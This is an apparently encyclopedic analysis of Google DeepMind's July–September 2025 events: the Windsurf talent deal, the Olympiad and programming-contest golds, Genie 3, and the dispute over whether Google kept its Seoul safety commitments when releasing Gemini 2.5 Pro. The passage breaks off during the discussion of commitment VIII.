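# Google DeepMind from July to September 2025: the Olympiad gold medal, Genie 3 and the third Frontier Safety Framework

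## Google DeepMind in mid-2025 and the hiring of Windsurf's founders

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial-intelligence laboratory, based in London. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google bought the company in 2014 and in 2023 merged it with Google Brain, a research group it had built in California. The laboratory develops Gemini, the family of AI models behind Google's chatbot of the same name. Google also uses Gemini in Search and other products, and sells access to outside developers.

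The most capable Gemini models are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best of their time. By mid-2025 Google and its rivals were trying to turn such models into agents. An agent takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot only answers a question. For example, an agent might edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Developers usually describe a new model in a model card, a document that explains what the model is, its limits and the safety tests it went through. Governments have also begun to test advanced models themselves. The British government does this through the UK AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

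Google DeepMind's main events between July and September 2025 were these:

- 11 July: Google hired the founders of Windsurf, a start-up that made AI tools for programmers.
- 21 July: Google DeepMind announced that a version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
- 5 August: it showed Genie 3, an AI system that generates simulated environments a user can move through.
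- 29 August: a group of UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a safety pledge.
- 22 September: it published version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, its own rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable models.

### The deal of 11 July

Windsurf made an integrated development environment (IDE), a program for writing, running and testing code, and built an AI agent into it. According to Garfinkle (2025), in *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, MIT classmates Varun Mohan and Douglas Chen started the company as Codeium in 2021 and renamed it in April 2025. Mohan was the chief executive. By that summer Windsurf had roughly 250 employees.

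OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tried to buy Windsurf first. In May 2025 the two companies entered a period of exclusivity over a sale at about $3 billion, and on 11 July an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Garfinkle that the period had expired, which left Windsurf free to deal with others. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent*, citing the news site The Information, attributes the failure to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which required OpenAI to share its technology. OpenAI failed to get an exception for Windsurf. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, a competing coding assistant, so a sale on those terms could have given a competitor access to Windsurf's technology. Anthropic had already restricted Windsurf's access to its Claude models after news of the talks got out, to keep the models from ending up with OpenAI.

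Google announced its own deal with Windsurf the day the exclusivity news broke. *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*, by the Reuters reporters Cai, Hu and Lamba, gives the fullest early account. Google took a non-exclusive licence to some of Windsurf's technology, so Windsurf still owned the technology and could license it to others. Google took no stake in Windsurf or control over it. Mohan, Chen and some of the research and development staff moved to Google DeepMind. Most of the other employees stayed at Windsurf, where Jeff Wang, the head of business, became interim chief executive and Graham Moreno, the head of global sales, became president.

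The widely repeated price of $2.4 billion is uncertain, and reports differ on what it covered. Cai and colleagues, citing one unnamed person, say Google paid that amount in licence fees. Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025) also cites unnamed people, but says the money covered both the staff and the licensing rights. According to The Information, as relayed by The Decoder, the total includes several years of pay for the people Google hired. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) gives the price as $2.3 billion. Google said it was taking no stake but declined to discuss other terms.

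Whether the $2.4 billion includes pay matters because a licence fee goes to Windsurf and can then reach all its shareholders, whereas pay goes only to the people who moved. If The Information was right, Windsurf's owners received well under $2.4 billion, and Google's offer was further from OpenAI's $3 billion than the headlines implied. The investors did reasonably well either way. They had put $243 million into a company last valued at $1.25 billion, and Cai and colleagues report that the investors would receive money from the licence fee and keep their shares.

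Google said it wanted Windsurf's people "to advance our work in agentic coding", and they were to work mainly on Gemini. A coding agent depends on tool use, in which the model calls other software, for example to search a code base or run a test, and acts on the result. Windsurf had built a product around this loop, and programmers used it every day. Google was behind in AI coding tools, where The Decoder named Copilot and Anthropic's Claude Code as the leaders at the time.

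### The staff who stayed behind

People in the industry use "acquihire" or "reverse acquihire" for a deal like this, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders but does not buy the start-up. Google had done the same with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, and Microsoft with Inflection AI a few months before that. The Windsurf deal drew more anger than most, mainly over money for the staff.

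Start-up employees usually accept part of their pay in shares or options that vest, meaning that employees earn them over several years. Typically nothing vests until they have worked for a full year, a threshold known as the cliff. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer pays for vested shares and often replaces the rest with its own. Under a licence there is no buyer. Peter Walker, who runs the data team at Carta, a company that manages share registers for start-ups, explained the day after the announcement that the company receives the fee and passes it to shareholders as a dividend (*Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal*, 2025). He first condemned the deal outright, then softened his view in an update, *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*. He wrote that employees with vested shares would get money, but that the position of everyone below the one-year cliff,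 by his account most of the workforce, remained very unclear. Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted* reported that people who had joined within the past year got nothing from Google's deal.

Vinod Khosla, the founder of the investment firm Khosla Ventures, called Windsurf a bad example of "founders leaving their teams behind and not even sharing the proceeds". TechCrunch quoted him in *More details emerge on how Windsurf’s VCs and founders got paid*. The article also reported that Google cancelled the existing stock grants of at least some of the people it hired and restarted their vesting, so they would wait another four years for their full payout in Google stock. TechCrunch's sources disagreed about the company left behind. One said that it had enough capital to pay its employees and keep operating, which would make the lack of a payout a choice.

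The founders' move to Google is defensible. The OpenAI sale had fallen through, a key supplier had cut the company's access to its models, and Google's terms left the remaining staff with the product, the customers and the right to sell both. Within three days, on Monday 14 July, Cognition, the start-up behind a coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy what remained of Windsurf. According to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Windsurf, the purchase included the intellectual property, the product, the trademark and the full remaining team. Cognition did not disclose the price. It promised every Windsurf employee a share of the proceeds, waived the one-year vesting cliff and sped up vesting for work already done.

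The worst outcome for the staff lasted a weekend. Cognition repaired it, though nothing in the reported terms of Google's deal obliged anyone to. In a note to employees, published as *The Next Chapter*, Wang was cheerful about the sale but blunt about what came before it, writing, "Last week, we lost our founders and our research team." Fortune's *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees* (2025) described lasting damage to trust between founders and their employees. The concern is plausible, because employees who take shares in place of salary are betting that an exit will pay everyone, and the Windsurf deal showed them that it might not.

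### The question of merger review

The second objection is that such deals escape the checks that apply to takeovers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before they complete a merger above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026), and the agencies can then examine the deal and try to block it. A purchase of Windsurf near the reported price would have far exceeded that threshold. But the law covers acquisitions of shares and assets. Google took no shares, and a non-exclusive licence leaves the asset with its owner. As Cai and colleagues noted at the time, regulators can still investigate a deal if they believe the parties structured it to avoid review or if it harms competition, but by then the people would already have moved.

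In January 2026 Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, said that the agency could examine talent deals even when nobody had filed a notification, Bloomberg reported in *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). A day later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in an interview that the agency was beginning to look at whether companies were using such deals to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). In February three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal, cited the Windsurf deal in a letter urging the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate deals by Google, Meta and Nvidia, which they described as de facto mergers. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said that reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid the reporting rules, Koenig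 reported in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026).

Regulators have been slow to follow their speeches with enforcement. In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the FTC had become better at spotting these deals before they close and was still studying whether its existing powers are enough. A survey by the law firm Torys, *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), describes warnings from both American agencies and the European Commission's efforts to get member states to refer such deals to it. The survey mentions no case against Google over Windsurf.

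Torys names the main harm that regulators fear: a large company removes a young competitor before it can grow, and leaves a shell behind. Meador has added a variant, in which a company hires people mainly to keep them from its rivals. Neither describes Windsurf very well, because Google put the team to work on a product, and the non-exclusive licence meant another competitor could buy the technology and keep selling it. Companies also argue, fairly, that engineers should be free to change jobs without a government filing. But the complaint about review still holds, because merger review exists to judge deals before their outcomes are known, and on 11 July 2025 nobody outside the negotiations could have known that Cognition would step in.

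### What became of the two halves

Google released the hired team's product, Antigravity, four months later, on 18 November 2025, the same day as the model Gemini 3 Pro. At launch, Google (2025) described it as a development platform in which agents plan, carry out and check tasks across the code editor, the terminal (where programmers type commands) and the web browser. The user assigns whole tasks to the agents and supervises them, whereas older assistants mostly helped to write the next few lines of code.

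Mohan wrote on X that Antigravity came from his team, according to VentureBeat's *Google Antigravity introduces agent-first architecture* (2025). In *Google Antigravity*, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that Kevin Hou, the engineer who presented Google's introductory video, had also worked at Windsurf. HackerNoon's *Gemini 3 arrives as Google pushes beyond autocomplete* (2025) describes a command users found in Antigravity's interface that still mentioned Cascade, the name of Windsurf's agent. This suggests that Google used the licensed code as well as the people it hired, which the licence presumably allowed.

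Opinions of the first version were mixed. VentureBeat reported complaints about errors and slow output. Willison thought at first glance that it was another copy of Cursor, a popular AI code editor, but found some interesting new ideas in it on a closer look. Gergely (2026), in *Antigravity 2.0 takes ‘IDE’ out of its new IDE*, called the original "pretty much a clone of Windsurf" and thought the May 2026 redesign resembled the desktop app of OpenAI's Codex. Google has nevertheless kept investing in Antigravity. In October 2026 it built the tool into the Gemini app for Mac, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Antigravity is now built into Gemini app for macOS*. Schneider's *How agents are reshaping software engineering* (2026), posted on Google's blog at the end of November, still introduced Mohan as the head of Antigravity.

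The part of Windsurf that Google left behind has done better than almost anyone predicted in July 2025. The Windsurf editor kept its name until 2 June 2026, when it became Devin Desktop. Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ* describes it as the same editor with the same features, although the screen for managing several agents now comes first. Wang, who had taken over Windsurf when its founders left, announced the change with Cognition's Scott Wu in *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering* (2026). Cognition's last valuation before it bought Windsurf was $4 billion. On 3 December 2026 Cognition (2026) announced that it had raised over $3 billion at a valuation of $78 billion, with Khosla's firm among the lead investors, and that its revenue was running at more than $1.4 billion a year. Cognition does not say how much of that revenue comes from the former Windsurf editor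 and how much from Devin, so the figures do not show what the company that Google left behind was worth.

The quarter's other four events led to three disputes: whether the Olympiad result and Genie 3 showed general ability, whether Google broke the voluntary safety commitments it made at a Seoul summit in May 2024, and whether the third Frontier Safety Framework was stricter or looser than the second.

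## The Olympiad gold medal and Genie 3: did they show general ability?

Google DeepMind presented both its Olympiad gold medal and Genie 3 as progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Olympiad is a six-question exam and Genie 3 generates explorable scenes, so neither tests general ability directly. The claim therefore depends on how far the methods and skills behind each result carry over to other work.

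### The exam and the system that sat it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants sit two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each, and write full proofs with pen and paper. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a total of 42. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 points, and roughly 8% of contestants win gold in a typical year.

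Gemini scored 35 points, as its project leaders Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. It got full marks on the first five problems and none on the sixth. Most students also struggled with the sixth problem, and only 6 of the 630 contestants got full marks on it, as Willison (2025) noted in a blog post on the announcement. Three members of the Chinese team beat Gemini with perfect scores, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

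The system was a version of Gemini running in Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel and can combine them before it answers. DeepMind trained it with new reinforcement learning techniques; reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The training data included multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. DeepMind also gave the model a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and added some general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. The model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language within the 4.5-hour limit. It had no access to the internet or other software.

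A year earlier, DeepMind had needed two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, to score 28 points, a silver-medal result. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the systems then computed for up to three days. In 2025, a language model from the same family that answers questions and writes code did better within the time students get, and no one had to translate the problems for it. DeepMind's case for generality rests largely on this change.

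### Who graded it, and who announced first

IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, graded Gemini's proofs. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score and said graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". The organisers certified only that the submitted answers were complete and correct, and did not review the system or how DeepMind ran it. Dolinar said the IMO could not verify how much computing power the AI companies used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results, according to Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*.

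Some of the people who marked the contest thought even "officially graded" went too far. A volunteer grader wrote in *IMO 2025* (2025) that such claims were "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a few coordinators is very different from grading through channels that all the officials endorse. According to *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, coordinators normally set marks using confidential marking schemes, after hearing from team leaders and conferring with each other. At the closing party, however, AI company staff walked around with laptops asking coordinators to assess scripts on the spot. Neither post names Google as one of those companies. DeepMind published its proofs, and outsiders who read them found them sound, so the score is not seriously in doubt.

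OpenAI had announced the same score, on the same five problems, two days before Google. It arranged its own grading by three former IMO medallists, who had to agree on every mark. The volunteer grader complained that an AI company's announcement came within an hour of the students receiving their medals, set off a rush of others and drew press attention away from the contestants. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an IMO board member had asked the company to wait until after the award ceremony, which it did. Demis Hassabis said Google had held back because the board had originally asked for a wait until the results were independently verified and the students had got their due. According to Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct whom Mowshowitz quotes, the companies working with the IMO had agreed on 16 July to announce nothing before 28 July. Google published on 21 July and, according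 to Hassabis, had permission to do so.

OpenAI seems to have followed the one request it received, but it could easily have found out what the organisers wanted. It also stayed outside the official process, so the public has weaker evidence for its score than for Google's.

### One exam, several scores

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, warned against simple comparisons of AI systems with each other or with students. He imagined a team leader who changes the rules of the exam by giving students days for each problem, rewriting the questions, letting all six students work together, steering them towards promising approaches, or submitting only the best of their answers. If the answers were poor, the leader could withdraw the team and never mention that it took part. Students who would struggle to win bronze under the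 normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these changes. Tao added that he was not referring to any single result and would not comment on self-reported scores whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance.

Some of Tao's concerns apply to Gemini. DeepMind kept to the time limit and did not change the questions, but parallel reasoning resembles a team sharing its progress, and the instructions contained hints. The four-and-a-half-hour limit also means little without knowing how many chips were running. Mowshowitz answered that almost any high-school student would still score zero with nearly all of the advantages Tao listed. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks the conditions explain the whole result, but it does not help compare one AI system with another. Tao was right about those comparisons, as the next few weeks showed.

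On 1 August Google released a version of Deep Think to subscribers of its most expensive plan. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that this version scored 60.7% on the same six problems, or about 25.5 points out of 42. That is a bronze-medal score, almost ten points below the July system's. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, or about 13 points, which is too low for a medal. The real gap between the two released models is probably wider, because Deep Think's score reflects single attempts, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's comes from the testing site MathArena, which had the model produce 32 answers to each problem and pick the best.

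The subscribers' version had received the same kinds of extra mathematical training as the July system, according to its model card. DeepMind gave the July system more thinking time and later called the subscribers' version "lightweight". This suggests that much of the ten-point gap came from a difference in the computing power used during the exam, though DeepMind did not publish a breakdown.

Huang and Yang, researchers outside Google, gained even more from a careful set-up. Their paper, *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, describes prompts that make a model repeatedly check and repair its own proof. With these prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had earned about 13 points on MathArena, reached gold level on the same problems. According to a commenter on the IMO coordinator's post, early prompts suggested using induction on problem 1, which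 is the sort of help Tao had in mind. The model subscribers got in the app in August was therefore noticeably weaker at mathematics than the one in the July headlines, though a skilled user could get better results than the app's from a cheaper model.

### How hard were the five problems?

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead criticises the exam itself. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The five problems that Gemini solved were rated from 5 to 25, and problem 6, which it did not solve, was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had as many problems rated 25 or below. DeepMind's systems had already solved harder problems. Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad by May 2025, and AlphaProof, its specialised predecessor, had solved one rated 40 in 2024.

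That was bad luck for DeepMind, since a problem rated 35 or 40 would have been a much better test. Epoch AI did find something new in the reliability of the proofs. The model could submit only one answer to each problem, and it got all five right without a logical gap. This is somewhat relevant to generality, because software can't check a proof written in plain language, or most work outside mathematics. The ability to tell a valid argument from one that only sounds valid would be useful in that work too.

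### From contests to research

On 17 September, Lin and Cheng (2025) reported in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10 of 12 problems in five hours under the organisers' supervision. That would have placed it second among 139 university teams. One of the problems it solved, which no team did, was to find how to set a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as fast as possible, when each duct can be open, closed or partly open. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any fixed set of priorities, a standard algorithm finds the best flow. Gemini then used the minimax theorem from game theory to turn the original problem into a quick search for the priorities that constrain the flow most.

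Lin and Cheng called the two golds a "profound leap in abstract problem-solving" and a significant step towards AGI. They argued that programming contests demand the same skills as designing drugs or microchips, namely understanding a complex problem, planning a solution in several steps and carrying it out without mistakes. The contest supports the view that DeepMind's methods work beyond mathematics. But the company had trained the model on very hard coding problems, and this time several Gemini agents worked on each problem and could run code to test their attempts. Success in two fields after special preparation for each is weaker evidence of general ability than success in a field without any. Contest problems are also short and have known answers.

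Many mathematicians made that last point in July. Riehl wrote that a research problem can take nine years rather than nine hours, and that the chatbots she tried were subtly wrong at the edge of her field. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) quoted, listed obstacles to autonomous research such as long-term planning and a lack of training data, but allowed that some or all of them might soon be overcome. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was less careful. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, he rejected former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year as "pure fantasy".

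Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported in April 2026 that the Olympiad results had persuaded mathematicians who once dismissed AI to try it. They found that it could help them prove new theorems, sometimes doing in a day what would have taken weeks or months. The article quotes Tao, who had been cautious in July, as saying that 2025 was the year AI became really useful for many different tasks. Whether Schmidt's prediction came true by his deadline depends on what counts as a world-class mathematician, but calling it "pure fantasy" was far too dismissive.

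These results show that moving from contest to research mathematics was much easier than the sceptics expected, and that DeepMind's forecast was closer to the truth than theirs. They do not make the July exam a better test, because nobody could have predicted from five moderately hard problems with known answers that new theorems would follow so soon. Results in mathematics also cannot show how well the same methods work where nobody can readily check an answer.

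### Genie 3

Genie 3 (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) is a world model, an AI system that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. A user types a description, such as a flight through an Icelandic canyon, and moves through the resulting scene. Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second at a resolution of 720p, the lower end of high definition.

Genie 3 generates the scene one frame at a time, basing each frame on the earlier frames and actions and the user's latest input. It must do this many times a second. It has no explicit three-dimensional model of the place, which other methods of making explorable scenes rely on. If the user turns away from a building and comes back, the trees beside it are the same only because the model can use earlier frames. This visual memory reaches back about a minute. Small errors build up from frame to frame, so the scene stays largely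 consistent for only a few minutes. The user can also type in changes while the scene is running, such as different weather or a new character, which DeepMind calls "promptable world events".

Genie 3's predecessor, Genie 2, did not run in real time. Reports disagree about how long a Genie 2 scene lasted. *Google's Genie 3 breaks through the real-time barrier for AI world models* (Buntz, 2025) gives about a minute, while BGR's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, Claims It Can Create Video Game Worlds* gives under 20 seconds. These figures may describe the longest scenes and typical scenes respectively, and Genie 3 clearly improved on both.

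DeepMind argues that world models matter to AGI because agents could train in them. An agent that learns by trial and error needs to practise, but practice in the real world is slow and expensive, and a mistake can break a robot. A good enough world model could supply an unlimited range of practice environments, including rare emergencies. DeepMind therefore tried Genie 3 with SIMA, its agent for three-dimensional virtual settings. Researchers gave SIMA a goal in a generated world, and SIMA pursued it by sending movement commands to Genie 3. Genie 3 did not receive the goal, so it could not simply generate footage of the agent succeeding.

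The test checked that the two systems could work together. It did not train SIMA in the generated worlds or measure whether SIMA improved. DeepMind also acknowledged that agents could perform only a narrow range of actions, that the model struggled with several independent characters in one scene, and that it could not reproduce real places accurately. Legible text usually appeared only if the user's description included it. DeepMind gave access to a small group of academics and creators, saying that it wanted to learn about the risks first.

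### Do skills learned in a generated world carry over?

An agent trained in a simulation also learns the simulation's mistakes. If objects in a generated kitchen slide too easily or vanish when the agent looks away, a robot trained there may fail in a real kitchen. Buntz argued the day after the launch that developers should judge such worlds by how well agents trained in them perform in reality, as well as by the usual measures of image quality. That is the right standard for DeepMind's claim, because a scene can look convincing even when its physics is wrong.

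Genie 3 had its first wider trial in January 2026, when Google opened a prototype to American subscribers. Google's *Project Genie* reports that each scene lasted at most 60 seconds, characters were sometimes hard to control, and the text-triggered events from the August demonstration were missing. Gizmodo's *Google's Project Genie Is Not for You* called it too early to talk of replacing video game developers. A public prototype is usually weaker than the research system behind it, as with Deep Think, so the 60-second limit reflects the cost of running Genie more than what it can do.

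Genie 4 followed in October 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it adds sound, speech and more realistic movement, and keeps scenes consistent for up to two minutes. Gangwar calls this double Genie 3's limit, which is true of the public prototype, but DeepMind had claimed a "few minutes" for Genie 3 in 2025. Progress on duration has therefore been slower than the two announcements suggest. Google still calls Genie a "key stepping stone" to AGI. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* disputes this, arguing that creating convincing fake worlds is not the same as understanding the real one.

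Objects in the generated worlds still change when they should not. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article, collects examples that viewers spotted in Google's own launch footage, including a castle tower that changes from square to round and a motorcyclist who acquires a helmet. These examples are anecdotal, and the article treats them that way. Such changes matter more in training than they would in a film, because an agent cannot learn to put something down and fetch it later if the object may have changed in the meantime.

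DeepMind now has a successor agent, SIMA 2, also for virtual worlds, and the Genie 4 launch included footage of a simulated humanoid robot playing checkers. Popular AI points out that such demonstrations do not show that a robot trained in these worlds would do equally well outside them. DeepMind's argument about agents is plausible, but later evidence has supported it less than it has supported the argument about mathematics. The missing evidence could come from training one group of robots partly in Genie's worlds and another without them, then giving both the same real tasks and counting the failures.

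## Did Google break its Seoul commitments?

On 29 August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking promises it made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They objected to how Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, five months earlier. The promises, called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, are voluntary, and no country enforces them. Whether Google broke them therefore depends on their wording, the dates, and what Google has disclosed about its tests.

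### What Google promised

Britain and South Korea, which hosted the summit, announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the date on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The policy archive AGORA (2024) reproduces the full text under the same title. In its preamble the companies agree, among other good practices, to "publicly report" what their models can do, their limits and their appropriate uses. Eight numbered commitments follow, of which these bear on the dispute:

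- **Commitment I:** companies will assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the models' lives, including before they deploy them. They should also consider results from outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example by independent testers or their home governments.
- **Commitment VII:** companies will be open with the public about how they carry out the first six commitments. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that is commercially sensitive to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.
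- **Commitment VIII:** companies will explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their models' risks. The examples it lists are governments, civil society, academics and the public.

The text does not define "deploy" and sets no deadline for publishing information about a particular model. It defines a company's home government as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. Google's is the US government, so the UK AI Security Institute counts only as another outside body, even though Google DeepMind is based in London.

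### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled it "experimental" and published no safety results with it. The commitments covered the model, since they apply to frontier models and Google said this one beat its rivals on industry benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the missing model card to TechCrunch. According to TIME, Doshi said Google had already run safety tests, but experimental releases were limited and meant to gather feedback, and Google would publish the card when the model went into production. Yet a few days earlier Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users, saying it wanted to get it into more people's hands "asap".

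Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the missing card also appeared to break a promise Google made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google told the magazine that it had tested the model internally before release. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development, says in its background paper *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google did not answer direct questions about whether the UK AI Security Institute had taken part in the testing.

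The first model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety and, according to PauseAI, did not mention outside testing. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the delay and the missing results suggested Google had not finished its safety tests before the release. He said Google might instead have finished them but now held results back until a model reached all its users.

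On 28 April, 34 days after the release, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version with detailed test results. It mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them. A longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), followed in June, when Google made the finished model generally available. The report described the outside testers only as civil society and commercial organisations.

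### The minister's answer and the letter

PauseAI published its complaint in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* and called a protest for 30 June. On 2 July, a written question in Parliament asked the government to assess whether Google had complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied on 7 July in an answer headed *Google* (2025). Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and that the UK AI Security Institute was discussing safety frameworks with the major developers. Clark also welcomed Google's plans to publish safety cases, which are reviewable written arguments that a model's severe risks are acceptably low. Clark did not say whether Google had complied.

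The parliamentarians' letter followed in August. PauseAI's British branch organised it, and its volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. The signatories, who now number 63, come from the UK Parliament and from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and Baroness Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) accuses Google of releasing the model without the transparency that commitment VIII requires, and calls this "a troubling breach of trust". It asks Google to:

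1. define deployment as the point at which the public can use a model;
2. publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models;
3. name the government agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the exact dates of their tests.

TIME and Nolan (2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) reported the letter the same day. Both wrongly date the Seoul summit to February 2024.

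### The three positions

The signatories mainly argue that a model anyone on the internet can use is deployed, even if its maker calls it "experimental", because the label does not change what people can do with the model or what harm it could cause. If a label could postpone a company's duties, the public would get safety information only after the period in which it was most exposed. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared the release to a carmaker asking the public to report back when the brakes fail.

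Google replied through a spokesperson that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis to TIME as three of the other testers, but also said that it had given the model to the UK institute only after the public release. Google's approach can reasonably be defended on the grounds that an early version may change within weeks, so a full report on it could soon be out of date, and that by August Google had published far more about the model than some competitors had about theirs.

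Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety practices, at first defended Google on different grounds. He pointed out that the promise to report a model's capabilities set no deadline. He also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from companies using powerful models internally, often before anyone outside has access. He thought Meta and xAI were far worse than Google at publishing test results.

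Others replied that people naturally expect a safety report in time to be useful, and that a company wanting an extra month or two should have said so when it signed. They also pointed Stein-Perlman to PauseAI's background paper and to Google's admission about the UK institute. He then accepted that, on balance, Google had not fully complied, but said he perhaps did not care much about these particular commitments.

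He was right that other companies had similar or worse records. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first card. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was not a frontier model. Nolan describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as brief as Google's. TIME reported that xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, released in July, although xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, said the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London. That is a fair answer to the charge of singling Google out, and other companies' failings don't affect whether Google kept its own promises.

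### Did Google assess the risks before deployment?

Google says it tested the model before 25 March, and nothing published contradicts that, but its documents do not show how much of the testing for severe risks it had finished by then. Google wrote in the May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that tests of the previous generation, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach dangerous levels of ability. The card then gives results for Gemini 2.5 itself, but does not show whether Google obtained them before or after the release. The forecast was right, although the new model set off a warning for cyberattacks. Inferring a new model's risks from its predecessor is a form of assessment, so Google probably met this part of commitment I, but only barely.

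The evidence on outside testing is worse for Google. According to the technical report, the outside groups spent several weeks testing a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro dated 6 May, six weeks after the public release on 25 March, and did not test the final version. Google gave the UK institute access only after that release. No published evidence shows that anyone outside the company tested the model before the public could use it.

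Whether this broke commitment I depends partly on what "deploy" means. Both the model card and the outside tests came in time for the finished product in June, but too late to inform the decision to release on 25 March. The signatories' reading, that the March release was a deployment, is the better one, because a product offered to hundreds of millions of people is deployed in any ordinary sense of the word.

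Even on that reading, Google has a defence. The phrase "as appropriate" lets companies judge when outside results are needed, and the wording is only that they "should" consider such results. Google's own rule weakens this defence. According to the technical report, outside groups review the most capable Gemini models with the largest jumps in ability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of them. It is hard to see why outside testing was appropriate in May but not in March. Google could still say that it had considered outside tests of Gemini 2.0 Pro. It therefore did not clearly break the wording of commitment I, but it did defeat much of the commitment's purpose. In its own paper, PauseAI likewise accuses Google only of violating the "spirit" of that commitment.

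### Did Google explain the part played by outsiders?

Commitment VIII does not depend on the meaning of "deploy", and it is not qualified by the phrase "as appropriate". It also lacks commitment VII's exception for sensitive information. Even that exception could hardly cover the fact that a government institute had tested a model.

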